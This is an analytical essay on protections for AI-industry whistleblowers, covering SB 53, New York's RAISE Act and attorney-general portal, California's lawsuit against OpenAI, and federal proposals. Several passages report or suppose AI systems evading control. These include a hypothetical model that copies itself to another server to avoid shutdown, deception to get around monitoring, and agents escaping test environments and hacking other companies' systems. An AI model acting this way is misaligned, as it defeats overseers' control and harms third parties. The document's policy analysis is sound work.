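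Achiam's worry is essentially the unilateralist's curse, and it was fairly accurate in the summer of 2024. No leading company was known to have a channel to all three recipients, so a company that accepted the letter's terms then would have had to tolerate public disclosures immediately. But it could have ended that obligation by building the channel. After that, his objection would apply mainly to insiders who decided for themselves that the channel had failed.

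Achiam also predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if they thought the researchers might later attack a launch in public. If so, fewer people would see evidence of a danger, and a reviewer would have fewer independent reports to compare. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had sought her views on launches knowing that she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that a company can welcome internal objections, but it is weaker evidence of how her colleagues would have treated someone who might take confidential information to a newspaper.

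Mowshowitz thought "carte blanche" was an exaggeration, but he agreed that the commitment on going public went too far. He doubted that any company's promise not to retaliate would be credible, and he expected the threat of disclosure to do a lot of damage. He would rely on conscience instead. Someone who saw a grave enough danger would break the rules and accept the consequences, though he thought companies should at least not sue or blacklist them.

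Other critics thought the signatories were too cautious. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, had expected to read about the dangers of AI but found a letter about contracts. His *The Open Letter* urged the signatories to speak out at once, even if they lost everything. Kokotajlo had already shown that he would give up a fortune to keep his right to criticise. But a system that depends on such sacrifices selects people who are certain or have savings, and neither trait makes them more likely to be right. It would also silence many insiders whose warnings are sound.

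Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) made a related complaint about the lack of detail. Kokotajlo's only specific allegation in the New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Casey Newton, who wrote the Platformer piece, acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges were so vague. Kokotajlo said on a podcast that the agreements did make it hard to give details, but that public information was enough to see the danger. The group's lawyer, Lawrence Lessig, told Gazetteer SF that former employees still worried about legal liability if they spoke.

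Readers of the letter couldn't tell whether the signatories had alarming evidence they couldn't share or only general fears. A trusted body that had heard them in confidence could have told the public which it was.

### A conditional bargain

The signatories offered to take their concerns to confidential reviewers first if companies provided adequate ones. This condition gives a company that wants to keep its secrets a reason to build a good reporting channel, because a poor one leaves its employees free to talk to reporters. It also avoids asking insiders to defer to a reviewer who doesn't yet exist or has a record of ignoring warnings.

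Still, it is hard to see how either side could rely on the deal. Confidentiality agreements already forbade most disclosures to the press, so the signatories could offer only their own willingness to comply. A colleague who never signed might be the one most convinced that the public must know. The companies' promise, meanwhile, would be voluntary. A company that buries warnings could refuse to make it, or make it and then fire a whistleblower for some other stated reason.

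A law could bind both sides better, and two signatories soon supported a bill with narrower terms than the letter's. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) urged California in August 2024 to pass SB 1047, an AI safety bill. They wrote that it would protect employees who told the state's Attorney General that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is a much higher threshold than any in the Right to Warn letter. They also praised the bill for protecting only disclosures to government officials. It would not have protected an insider who went to the press after officials ignored their report, so Saunders and Kokotajlo were prepared to accept legal protection without the fallback they had asked for in June.

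## California's SB 53

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which included the whistleblower protection that Saunders and Kokotajlo had supported. A year later he signed a less demanding bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires AI developers to publish safety documents and report serious incidents. It also adds sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the state's Labor Code, which protect some insiders who warn officials or people inside the company, but don't protect insiders who go to the press.

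### Whom the law protects, and for what

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that she is disclosing a violation of law, according to the text on FindLaw. SB 53 also protects employees who disclose dangers that break no law, but only if the danger is a "catastrophic risk" and the employee is a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

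| | Violation of law (section 1102.5) | Catastrophic risk that breaks no law (section 1107.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Any employee | Covered employees only |
| Recipients outside the company | Any government or law enforcement agency | The attorney general or a federal authority |
| Recipients inside the company | A superior, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem | The same, but the colleague must also be a covered employee |
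| Trade secrets | Employers may still act against employees who breach their confidentiality | No such exception |

The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law, so an insider reporting such a danger would have to rely on section 1107.1. Its wording seems to protect her even if her evidence contains trade secrets.

SB 53 also makes the older statute more useful, because it creates new duties that a company can violate. A frontier developer (one that has trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations) must report critical safety incidents to the state and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish and follow a framework for managing such risks. If managers at a large developer cut short the testing the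 company committed to in its framework, which was Hilton's worry, they are now probably violating state law, and any employee could report it.

Who counts as a covered employee is less clear. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death, injury or property damage;
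- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, other than in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a broad reading of the law would cover everyone who works on information security, since they help protect the model weights. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or only its specialists in catastrophic risk. A court may have to decide. Until then, an engineer who comes across a danger while doing other work can't be sure she is protected, and may leave it to someone else to report.

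Neither statute protects contractors, although the Institute for Law & AI notes that AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. SB 53 also does not mention former employees. Eight of the thirteen people who signed the Right to Warn letter had already left their companies.

It is also hard to say which companies the law covers now. As of January 26, 2026, the Institute for Law & AI knew of only two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and considered only OpenAI large. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, had described Anthropic as a large firm subject to the law. Outsiders can't easily settle this because the test depends on how much computing power a company has used, which the company might not publish. The computing and revenue thresholds are fixed while training runs and revenues grow, so the law probably covers more companies now than it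 did in January. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

### Fifty people, a billion dollars and a single incident

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. A fall in the developer's share price doesn't count as property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

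The researcher with the bioweapon result would probably qualify, because she tests models for dangers and the model gave the kind of help that the definition describes. The law excludes risks from information that people can find in much the same form without an AI model, so the company's best reply might be that this information is available elsewhere.

Other serious dangers fall outside the definition. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a model might threaten hundreds of lives through separate accidents at different times, none of which kills more than fifty people. A human-directed cyberattack doesn't count either, however large. The law also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. New York's whistleblower law, by contrast, can cover a danger to a single person.

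Under SB 53, covered employees may report a danger that the company's activities pose, including harm that has not happened yet. A table in the San Francisco Public Press article marks the law as giving no protection before harm occurs, which seems to be a misreading of the threshold. Most of the critical safety incidents do require harm, but they define which employees the law covers, not what those employees may report.

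Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need a crystal ball to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The law requires only that the whistleblower have reasonable cause for the belief, a much easier test than proof. But a whistleblower may still struggle to predict whether a judge, years later, will find her estimate of the casualties reasonable, especially when the danger is new and there are no past accidents to point to.

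### Who may hear the warning

A covered employee may go first to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Unlike the Right to Warn signatories' proposal, SB 53 does not protect her if she goes public after those recipients fail to act. The Institute for Law & AI notes that this is true even when the danger is imminent.

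The list does not include outside evaluators such as METR, so the law would not protect an employee for sharing a warning with one. The law also doesn't define "federal authority", and both the Institute for Law & AI and Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, question whether the term includes members of Congress. Luskin also says it is unclear whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. The context suggests California's, and the federal one would presumably count as a federal authority anyway.

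Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can anonymously report information that they believe in good faith shows a catastrophic danger or a violation of the new AI rules. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

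Good faith is a lower standard than reasonable cause, so an employee could use the reporting channel as intended and still be unprotected from retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI describes an employee who reports honestly but on weak evidence. If the company identifies and punishes her, she has no claim under section 1107.1. The law doesn't forbid companies from trying to identify anonymous reporters.

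The exception for people she has accused also depends on how she writes her report. If she writes that "the company" is about to release a dangerous model, the report may go to the executive who ordered the release. If she writes that he ignored the test results, the company must keep the report from him.

### One report, two routes

Suppose a researcher at a large frontier developer tests whether a new model will shut down when ordered to. In several runs, the model copies itself to another server and keeps working. Nobody has been hurt, and the company plans to release the model in six weeks.

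Her job is to assess such risks, so she is almost certainly a covered employee. Evading the developer's control is one of the three kinds of behaviour in the definition, but she also needs reasonable cause to believe that the model could cause more than fifty casualties or a billion dollars of damage in one incident. Her report should therefore explain what an escaped model might do next, such as attack a hospital network's computers.

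The company probably hasn't broken the law. The model misbehaved in a test designed to see whether it would, so this isn't a critical safety incident that the company must report. If the model had deceived its developer in the same way during ordinary use, the company might have had to tell the state within 15 days, and any employee could have reported the company if it didn't. So officials may have less power over a danger that a company finds through careful testing than over one it finds by accident.

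The employee first uses the company's anonymous channel. SB 53 requires the channel to be "reasonable" without defining the word, so the company's lawyers, whose duty is to the company, may be the first to read her report. A month later, the company can satisfy the law by telling her that it is still investigating. The law sets no deadline for finishing the investigation, and the model goes on sale two weeks after that update.

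The directors may not have heard of her report by then. If the company shares reports with them only once a quarter, a report that arrives at a random time waits about six and a half weeks on average and up to three months. Once the directors see it, they don't have to discuss it or reply to her. The company could also close the case and tell her only that it had taken no action. She wouldn't learn whether someone had found a mistake in her test or had never looked at it.

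She can go to the attorney general without waiting for any of this. SB 53 lets covered employees use his existing whistleblower hotline, and he must refer each call to the appropriate authority for review and possible investigation (FindLaw, *California Code, Labor Code*). When an AI danger breaks no law, it isn't obvious which authority that is. The Institute for Law & AI notes that no federal body has established jurisdiction over such risks and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. Nothing in SB 53 requires him to investigate her report, reply to her or decide by any date. He may have other ways to act, since he sued OpenAI in November 2026 for public nuisance and unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

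Even a willing attorney general would need people who can judge the test. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for members of the state Assembly, reports that the Department of Justice estimates its costs at about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that. The money would pay for eight attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, and for outside consultants. The consultants might understand the researcher's evidence, but the permanent staff listed include no AI specialist.

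A covered employee's report of a danger that breaks no law goes to the attorney general or a federal authority, but some of the information that would help to check it goes to the Office of Emergency Services. Companies send that office incident reports, and large developers also send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The two state offices may pass reports to each other but don't have to, so the attorney general might spend weeks asking the company for an assessment whose summary the Office of Emergency Services already holds.

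The hotline rules in FindLaw's text require officials to keep a whistleblower's name and her employer's name confidential during the initial review, although the Institute for Law & AI writes that the external channels have no confidentiality requirement. The hotline rules don't protect her name after that review, or if she sends a letter instead of calling. SB 53 exempts her report from California's public records law, so a journalist can't obtain it by request. The attorney general may share the report with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. He must first consider trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but he isn't required to consider her identity.

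### If the company fires her

An employee fired after making a report can sue. Under section 1107.1 (FindLaw's text, in force in 2026), she has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much stricter standard, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate and unrelated reasons. A judge can order temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and must consider whether refusing would deter other employees from speaking up. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. If she wins, the company may have to pay her legal fees.

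These protections are useful, but they concern her job. A judge can order the company to rehire her without deciding whether the model is dangerous, and the company can keep selling the model.

The Institute for Law & AI puts the penalty for violating SB 53's whistleblower protections at $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking the law's other rules. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $10,000 is 0.002% of that revenue. The penalty may not apply when a company retaliates against an employee for reporting a danger that breaks no law. Section 1102.5 sets the penalty for each violation "of this section", but section 1107.1, which protects such reports, has no penalty of its own. SB 1047 had expressly applied that penalty. A lawsuit could cost the company much more, though Luskin criticizes SB 53 for not specifying back pay or other damages.

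The law also forbids contracts that prevent a covered employee from making these reports. This should rule out agreements like the one OpenAI gave Kokotajlo, at least where they would stop a report to the attorney general. But SB 53 has no specific rule about shares, which at AI companies may be worth far more than an employee's salary.

### What the public will learn

From January 1, 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual report on the warnings from covered employees that he has reviewed. It must contain only anonymous, combined information and omit anything that would expose an employee, a trade secret or a security weakness. The enacted text only requires him to send the report to the Legislature and the Governor, although the Assembly analysis describes a duty to publish it. The report will presumably become public anyway.

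The report could show, for example, that officials reviewed twelve warnings in a year, but it might not show whether they concerned one company or six, or what anyone did about them. It omits warnings that went only to managers or federal officials, and any that the attorney general received but never reviewed. An empty report could mean that employees saw no dangers or that they didn't trust the channel.

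The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have allowed more informative disclosures. The attorney general or the Labor Commissioner could have published a complaint, or a summary of it, if they concluded that this would serve the public interest. They would have had to remove confidential information and anything likely to create an unreasonable risk to public safety. This is close to the public warning that Saunders wanted from an independent expert body.

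Such a power is most valuable when officials believe a warning but have no legal means of stopping the company. In the example of the escaping model, SB 1047 would have let the attorney general tell customers about the problem before the release. SB 53 gives him no power to publish an individual warning. He can pass the researcher's report to other parts of government and hope that one of them can act. SB 1047 would not have guaranteed publication either, since he could have chosen to publish nothing.

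### How the drafts narrowed

The first versions of SB 53 protected many more people than later ones. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) summarises the draft of March 27, 2025, which covered any employee of a developer. The committee's analysts reasoned that most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate advanced models without help from insiders.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, March 2025 draft | SB 53 as signed |
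|---|---|---|---|
| Who could report a lawful danger | Employees, corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on the risks | Employees | Covered employees |
| Danger | An unreasonable risk of critical harm | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident |
| Recipients | Attorney general, Labor Commissioner | Attorney general, federal authorities, a colleague with power to investigate | The same as in the draft, plus a superior |

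Some changes strengthened the bill. The casualty threshold fell from 100 to 50. The March draft required that the developer's activities "will result in" the harm, while the final law requires only that they materially contribute to it. The San Francisco Public Press concludes that SB 53 offers less protection than SB 1047 on every measure, but SB 53 protects disclosures to more recipients. SB 1047 did not expressly protect an employee who told a federal agency about a danger that broke no law.

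Late amendments, made between September 2 and September 5, 2025, replaced dozens of lines and added the largest restriction, limiting protection to employees in safety roles, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The limiting phrase, about assessing, managing or addressing risk, excludes most employees. SB 1047 had used almost the same phrase to add contractors and advisers to a list that already included all employees.

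Members of the Assembly may not have noticed the late amendments. The Assembly analysis of the September 5 version still describes protection for "an employee" who reports a "critical risk", both terms from the older draft. Wiener later told the San Francisco Public Press that he couldn't recall the details of the amendments, and his office declined to name the people involved. His staff acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and said that Anthropic had provided technical assistance. These statements don't show who asked for which change.

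Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrowing. He said that if too many people were protected, many more might use the protection unfairly against companies, and that the authors took companies' worries about trade secrets and bad publicity seriously. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association that opposed the bill, had objected that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague and left too much to the subjective judgment of whistleblowers and regulators.

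Gandhi's argument resembles the unilateralist's curse, and the example of ten insiders gives an idea of how much the restriction might achieve. With a single reviewer, 78% of sound warnings and 8% of unsound ones got through. If only three of the ten are covered employees, and the other seven stay silent because they have no protection, the chance that at least one of the three reports a sound warning is 1 − 0.70³, or 66%. The reviewer passes 80% of those, so 53% of sound warnings get through. The share of unsound warnings that get through falls to 3%.

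At even odds, this is an improvement only if a false alarm does nearly five times as much harm as a missed warning. That seems unlikely when the recipient is an attorney general who reads the report in confidence. The harms that worried Gandhi come mostly from publicity, and SB 53 had already dealt with those by leaving the press off its list. Restricting who may speak to a confidential reviewer adds little protection for companies and loses many sound warnings.

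### The case for the final design

The restriction looks better if safety staff are much better judges than their colleagues. The Institute for Law & AI lists this among the law's advantages, since the people responsible for critical safety incidents are probably the best placed to assess them. If each of the three covered employees would report half of all sound warnings and only 2% of unsound ones, the reviewer would let through 70% of sound warnings and 1% of unsound ones, which is arguably better than the result with all ten insiders. It is unclear whether safety staff are that much better, and they would miss any danger that only an uncovered colleague had seen.

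The law also lets covered employees raise a concern with a colleague who can investigate it, and at many companies this will be someone on the safety team. That colleague might rerun the relevant test the same afternoon. If the warning is mistaken, this can reveal the mistake quickly and with almost no harm.

The quarterly report to directors is another strength. The Right to Warn signatories proposed that boards receive each warning directly. SB 53's version is slower, but managers still can't lawfully keep reports made through the channel from the whole board indefinitely. A director who sees three reports about the same model in one quarter has grounds to ask why, even if managers dismissed each one separately.

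Being free to choose a recipient helps an insider who distrusts her managers or thinks officials won't understand her evidence. But it also makes two reports less likely to reach the same recipient, a drawback that SB 53's supporters don't discuss. In the example, two independent reports reached the same recipient for 85% of sound warnings. If each of the ten insiders who reports is equally likely to choose the company or the attorney general, the chance that either recipient gets two reports falls to 73%. If they spread their reports evenly over all four permitted recipients, it falls to 56%. The attorney general and the board don't have to tell each other what they have received.

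A covered employee can avoid this by sending the same report to the company's anonymous channel and the attorney general on the same day, which SB 53 allows. Doing so is riskier for her, because an inquiry from the attorney general could help the company identify her as the author of the anonymous report.

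## Attorneys general, federal agencies and Congress

SB 53 lets some employees warn California's attorney general. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, went further on September 17, 2026, when she published an alert urging people who work at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal conduct to her office. They can do so anonymously through a secure online portal, according to FingerLakes1's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The alert covers any worker with relevant inside knowledge, not only safety staff, and James named no company or investigation.

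She asked about both unsafe and illegal conduct, but her powers mostly concern illegal conduct. Her statement in Our Town Downtown's *Prosecutors vs. AI* encouraged people to report technologies "that are violating the law". Her office can enforce the SHIELD Act, a state law requiring reasonable data security, and can bring civil cases over fraud, hacking and breaches of privacy. An engineer whose company lets its AI agents break into other people's computers can therefore bring her a strong case. A researcher whose company's model gives good advice on biological weapons has a weaker one, unless the company has also misled its customers about the model's safety.

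The alert may also have improved some internal channels. In a briefing on Mondaq, a law firm warned AI companies that their employees' concerns, "whether well-founded or not", might now reach the attorney general. It advised them to make sure staff could raise safety concerns effectively inside the company, and to consider whether they had to start preserving documents. Both steps would help a later reviewer, even if no employee ever used the portal.

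### The RAISE Act and a new enforcement unit

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers must then publish safety plans and comply with them, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. They must also report safety incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, as Government Technology explains, compared with the usual 15 days in California. The attorney general can sue developers that don't comply. As in California, an employee could then report a company that skips a test it promised.

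The bill originally protected employees, as Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* described. Those protections seem to have been removed before the governor signed the bill. Lawyers' summaries of the final law, including Mondaq's, list duties to publish plans and report incidents but no whistleblower protection. This probably matters less in New York than elsewhere because, as Sayidali and colleagues note, the state's existing whistleblower law isn't limited to reports of legal violations.

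Under the RAISE Act, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will assess the large developers and report on them every year, while the attorney general takes companies to court and runs the whistleblower portal. An employee's report may therefore go to the attorney general's lawyers, while the people who study that company's safety plans work in another department. California similarly divides the work between its attorney general and its Office of Emergency Services.

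James may have had this problem partly in mind when she announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit on November 17. The unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and provide technical expertise for investigations elsewhere in her office, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). A team that reads every AI complaint can notice when two concern the same model. California's hotline staff are less likely to notice this because they refer each call to whichever authority seems appropriate.

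The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that James was still hiring attorneys for the unit at the end of November. Attorneys can tell whether a company has broken a published promise, but they would need outside help to tell whether a researcher had misread her bioweapon test. If that help comes from people who also work for AI companies, the office will have to check them for conflicts of interest.

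### California's case against OpenAI

On July 16, 2026, the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that an unidentified intruder had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Los Angeles Times reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI in September. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* dates the subpoena to October. Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, four months after Hugging Face's disclosure.

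Unlike a newspaper, an attorney general can issue subpoenas. California Attorney General Bonta writes in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK cautions that OpenAI itself reported these cases and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders.

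The case is weak evidence about confidential reporting because it could start without an insider. The victim announced the attack and OpenAI admitted responsibility. In the introduction to his complaint, Bonta relies on those public events and on OpenAI's admissions to his office. He also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control in the near future, but as a general opinion about AI, not as a report of what happened in the tests.

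An insider could still have helped Bonta a great deal. An investigator who doesn't know which records exist has trouble noticing that some are missing. Someone who had worked on the 80 incidents could tell him which logs to demand and which answers were incomplete. When his office announced the suit, it invited anyone with relevant information to come forward, so it seems to want such help.

A tip to California's attorney general might not have prevented the attack. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before it, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other companies' resources. Suppose an engineer had noticed those signs in late June and called the attorney general's hotline. California's older whistleblower statute might have protected her even if she had no safety role, because using other people's computers without permission may well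 be illegal. But Bonta took about two months to issue a subpoena after the attack became public. To prevent it, he would have had to act within days, by calling OpenAI or warning the companies whose systems the agents were using.

Bonta claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to a considerable number of people. Neither claim is specific to AI. This partly answers the Institute for Law & AI's worry that the attorney general has no clear mandate over dangers that break no law. If the nuisance claim succeeds, he could ask a court to stop some dangerous tests without showing that they violated an AI statute. No court has ruled on the nuisance claim yet.

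He wants the judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, along with penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would come to only $200,000 per defendant, so an order to change OpenAI's practices would matter far more.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the incident and to its stronger safeguards. He also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would keep doing so, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). His account of OpenAI's cooperation is hard to reconcile with Bonta's, and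 the redacted documents that might resolve the disagreement are not public.

### Elected reviewers

Many attorneys general are elected, and Mondaq's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* argues that this pushes them to act on AI risks even where legal standards are still developing. In an NBC exit poll at the November midterms, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Bonta's lawsuit and James's new unit followed two weeks later, on consecutive days. The timing may be a coincidence, but officials can win votes with a public lawsuit and not with a private finding that an insider misread her test. An elected reviewer may therefore be too ready to believe a warning that would make for a popular lawsuit.

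Bonta also faces pressure not to act against AI companies. The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued one of those two companies anyway, which suggests that the money doesn't stop him from acting against them. But he could more easily ignore a secret warning, because the public would never know.

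Elections also change who holds the office. Thirteen new state attorneys general, some of whom campaigned on AI safety, will take over in January 2027. If an insider chooses an office because she trusts the official who runs it, a successor may decide what to do with her report.

### Federal agencies

Some federal agencies are probably better equipped than a state office to assess an AI model. In June 2026, President Trump asked developers to voluntarily submit their most advanced models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. He told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for assessing the models. But the company decides whether to submit a model, and an agency that sees only what the company sends may need an employee to tell it what is missing.

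The government has also shown that it can act quickly. That same month it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). It lifted the controls at the end of the month, after members of Congress had questioned their legal basis and a legal technology firm had sued. An official with that much power could stop a dangerous release in time. A mistaken warning could also take a useful product away from its users, even if the warning never reached the press.

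The best-known complaint by AI insiders to a federal agency concerned staff contracts rather than AI models. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws that protect investors. They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to whistleblower rewards. An SEC rule forbids anyone from impeding reports of possible securities violations to the commission, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate, inspect all such agreements, fine OpenAI for each improper one, and make the company tell current and former staff that they were free to report.

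OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action over the complaint. Outsiders can't tell whether it looked into the agreements and found nothing to punish, was satisfied with the changes, or never pursued the matter.

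The SEC could nonetheless judge what the whistleblowers sent. A securities lawyer can tell whether a severance agreement contains a forbidden clause without understanding AI. Sayidali and colleagues credit the SEC's rules with finally targeting the tactics that financial companies used to buy silence. The SEC would have been a poor recipient for the bioweapon result, though, unless the company had also misled investors about it. Relevant expertise also doesn't guarantee action. The SEC understood fraud well and still mishandled tips about Bernard Madoff.

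Insiders had sent the complaint to a regulator, but it reached the press within weeks because the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, gave the letter to reporters.

### Six Meta insiders and the Senate

Members of Congress can hold hearings, demand documents and propose laws even if no company has broken the law. They can also publish what they learn. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers aloud at a subcommittee meeting and put thousands of pages into its record. An insider who writes to Congress therefore has less control over publicity than one who writes to an attorney general. That may suit her if she wants publicity as a fallback, but not if her evidence would be dangerous to publish.

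Six Meta insiders reported child-safety concerns to the Senate Judiciary Committee and Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. Two testified publicly on September 9, 2025, at a hearing about allegations that Meta had suppressed child-safety research, and the other four stayed anonymous. On July 1, 2026, Senator Grassley, who chairs the committee, received a letter alleging that Meta had recently dismissed two of the four, Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, after they cooperated with his office. EIN Presswire's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026) reproduces his July 22 letter to Meta.

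The allegation remains unproven. According to the letter to Grassley, both men had consistently received excellent performance reviews, which makes poor work a less likely reason for their dismissal but doesn't show what the reason was. If the allegation is true, Meta identified the men even though their names had been withheld from the public. So few people may have worked on the research discussed at the hearing that Meta had only a short list of suspects.

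DeFriez and Sevedge also complain that Meta treats people who report misconduct to Congress as "leakers". Their letter cites an article about a team that Meta set up to "hunt for insider threats". According to the same article, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that a leak was more likely to prevent a change of course than to cause one. If a company treats a report to a Senate committee the same way as a call to a newspaper, its employees lose much of their reason to choose the committee.

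With six whistleblowers instead of one, the committee's staff could compare accounts and ask about any differences. The two who testified could speak in public while the others supported them in private. This is a better way to pool reports than most of those AI insiders have now, though the six were colleagues and may have learned some of the same facts from one another.

Getting an answer from Meta was harder. Grassley had written to the company in April 2025 about another whistleblower, Sarah Wynn-Williams, and fifteen months later he said it still hadn't fully responded. In his new letter he asked for answers by August 4. A chairman's letter has no legal force unless a subpoena follows it, so the deadline could only put pressure on Meta.

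Congress may also find an AI test harder to judge than research on children. The Senate's sergeant at arms, who oversees its cybersecurity, allows staff to use three ordinary chatbots but has not authorised more advanced tools such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, according to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026). These tools let AI agents carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. A Senate aide who has never watched an agent work may struggle to tell whether one really escaped its test environment or just showed a harmless quirk. The restriction has a reasonable purpose, since such tools might send Senate data elsewhere, possibly including whistleblowers' reports. An aide could still ask outside experts for help if the insider agreed to share her evidence with them.

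### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with two other Republican senators and three Democrats. The bill would protect current and former AI employees and contractors throughout the country who report violations of federal law in the development or use of AI, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a company's failure to "appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They would need only a reasonable belief that what they report fits one of these descriptions.

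Sayidali and colleagues consider this the strongest of the federal proposals. They note that federal whistleblower law has used the words "substantial and specific" for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. Unlike SB 53, the bill sets no minimum number of deaths. The word "specific" probably still excludes a general fear that AI is advancing too quickly, so some signatories of the Right to Warn letter would have had nothing to report under the bill.

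The bill's wording could also cause problems for an insider who reports a danger too early. If the danger breaks no law, the bill covers a report that the company failed to respond to it, but may not cover a report of the danger alone. Suppose the researcher finds that her model helps people make biological weapons and writes to a senator the same afternoon. Her managers haven't failed to respond, because they don't know yet. Her position would be much stronger if she wrote after they had seen the result and decided to release the model anyway. The bill doesn't require her to go to her employer first, but a cautious lawyer might tell her to do so and to keep a record of the reply.

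The permitted recipients outside the company are the U.S. attorney general, any regulatory or law enforcement agency, and any member or committee of Congress. Listing Congress would remove the doubt SB 53 leaves about whether it counts. An insider could also tell a supervisor or anyone else at the company who she reasonably believes can investigate or stop the misconduct. The list excludes the press and outside evaluators such as METR. As in SB 53, an insider who gets no response from any permitted recipient would have no protection if she then called a reporter.

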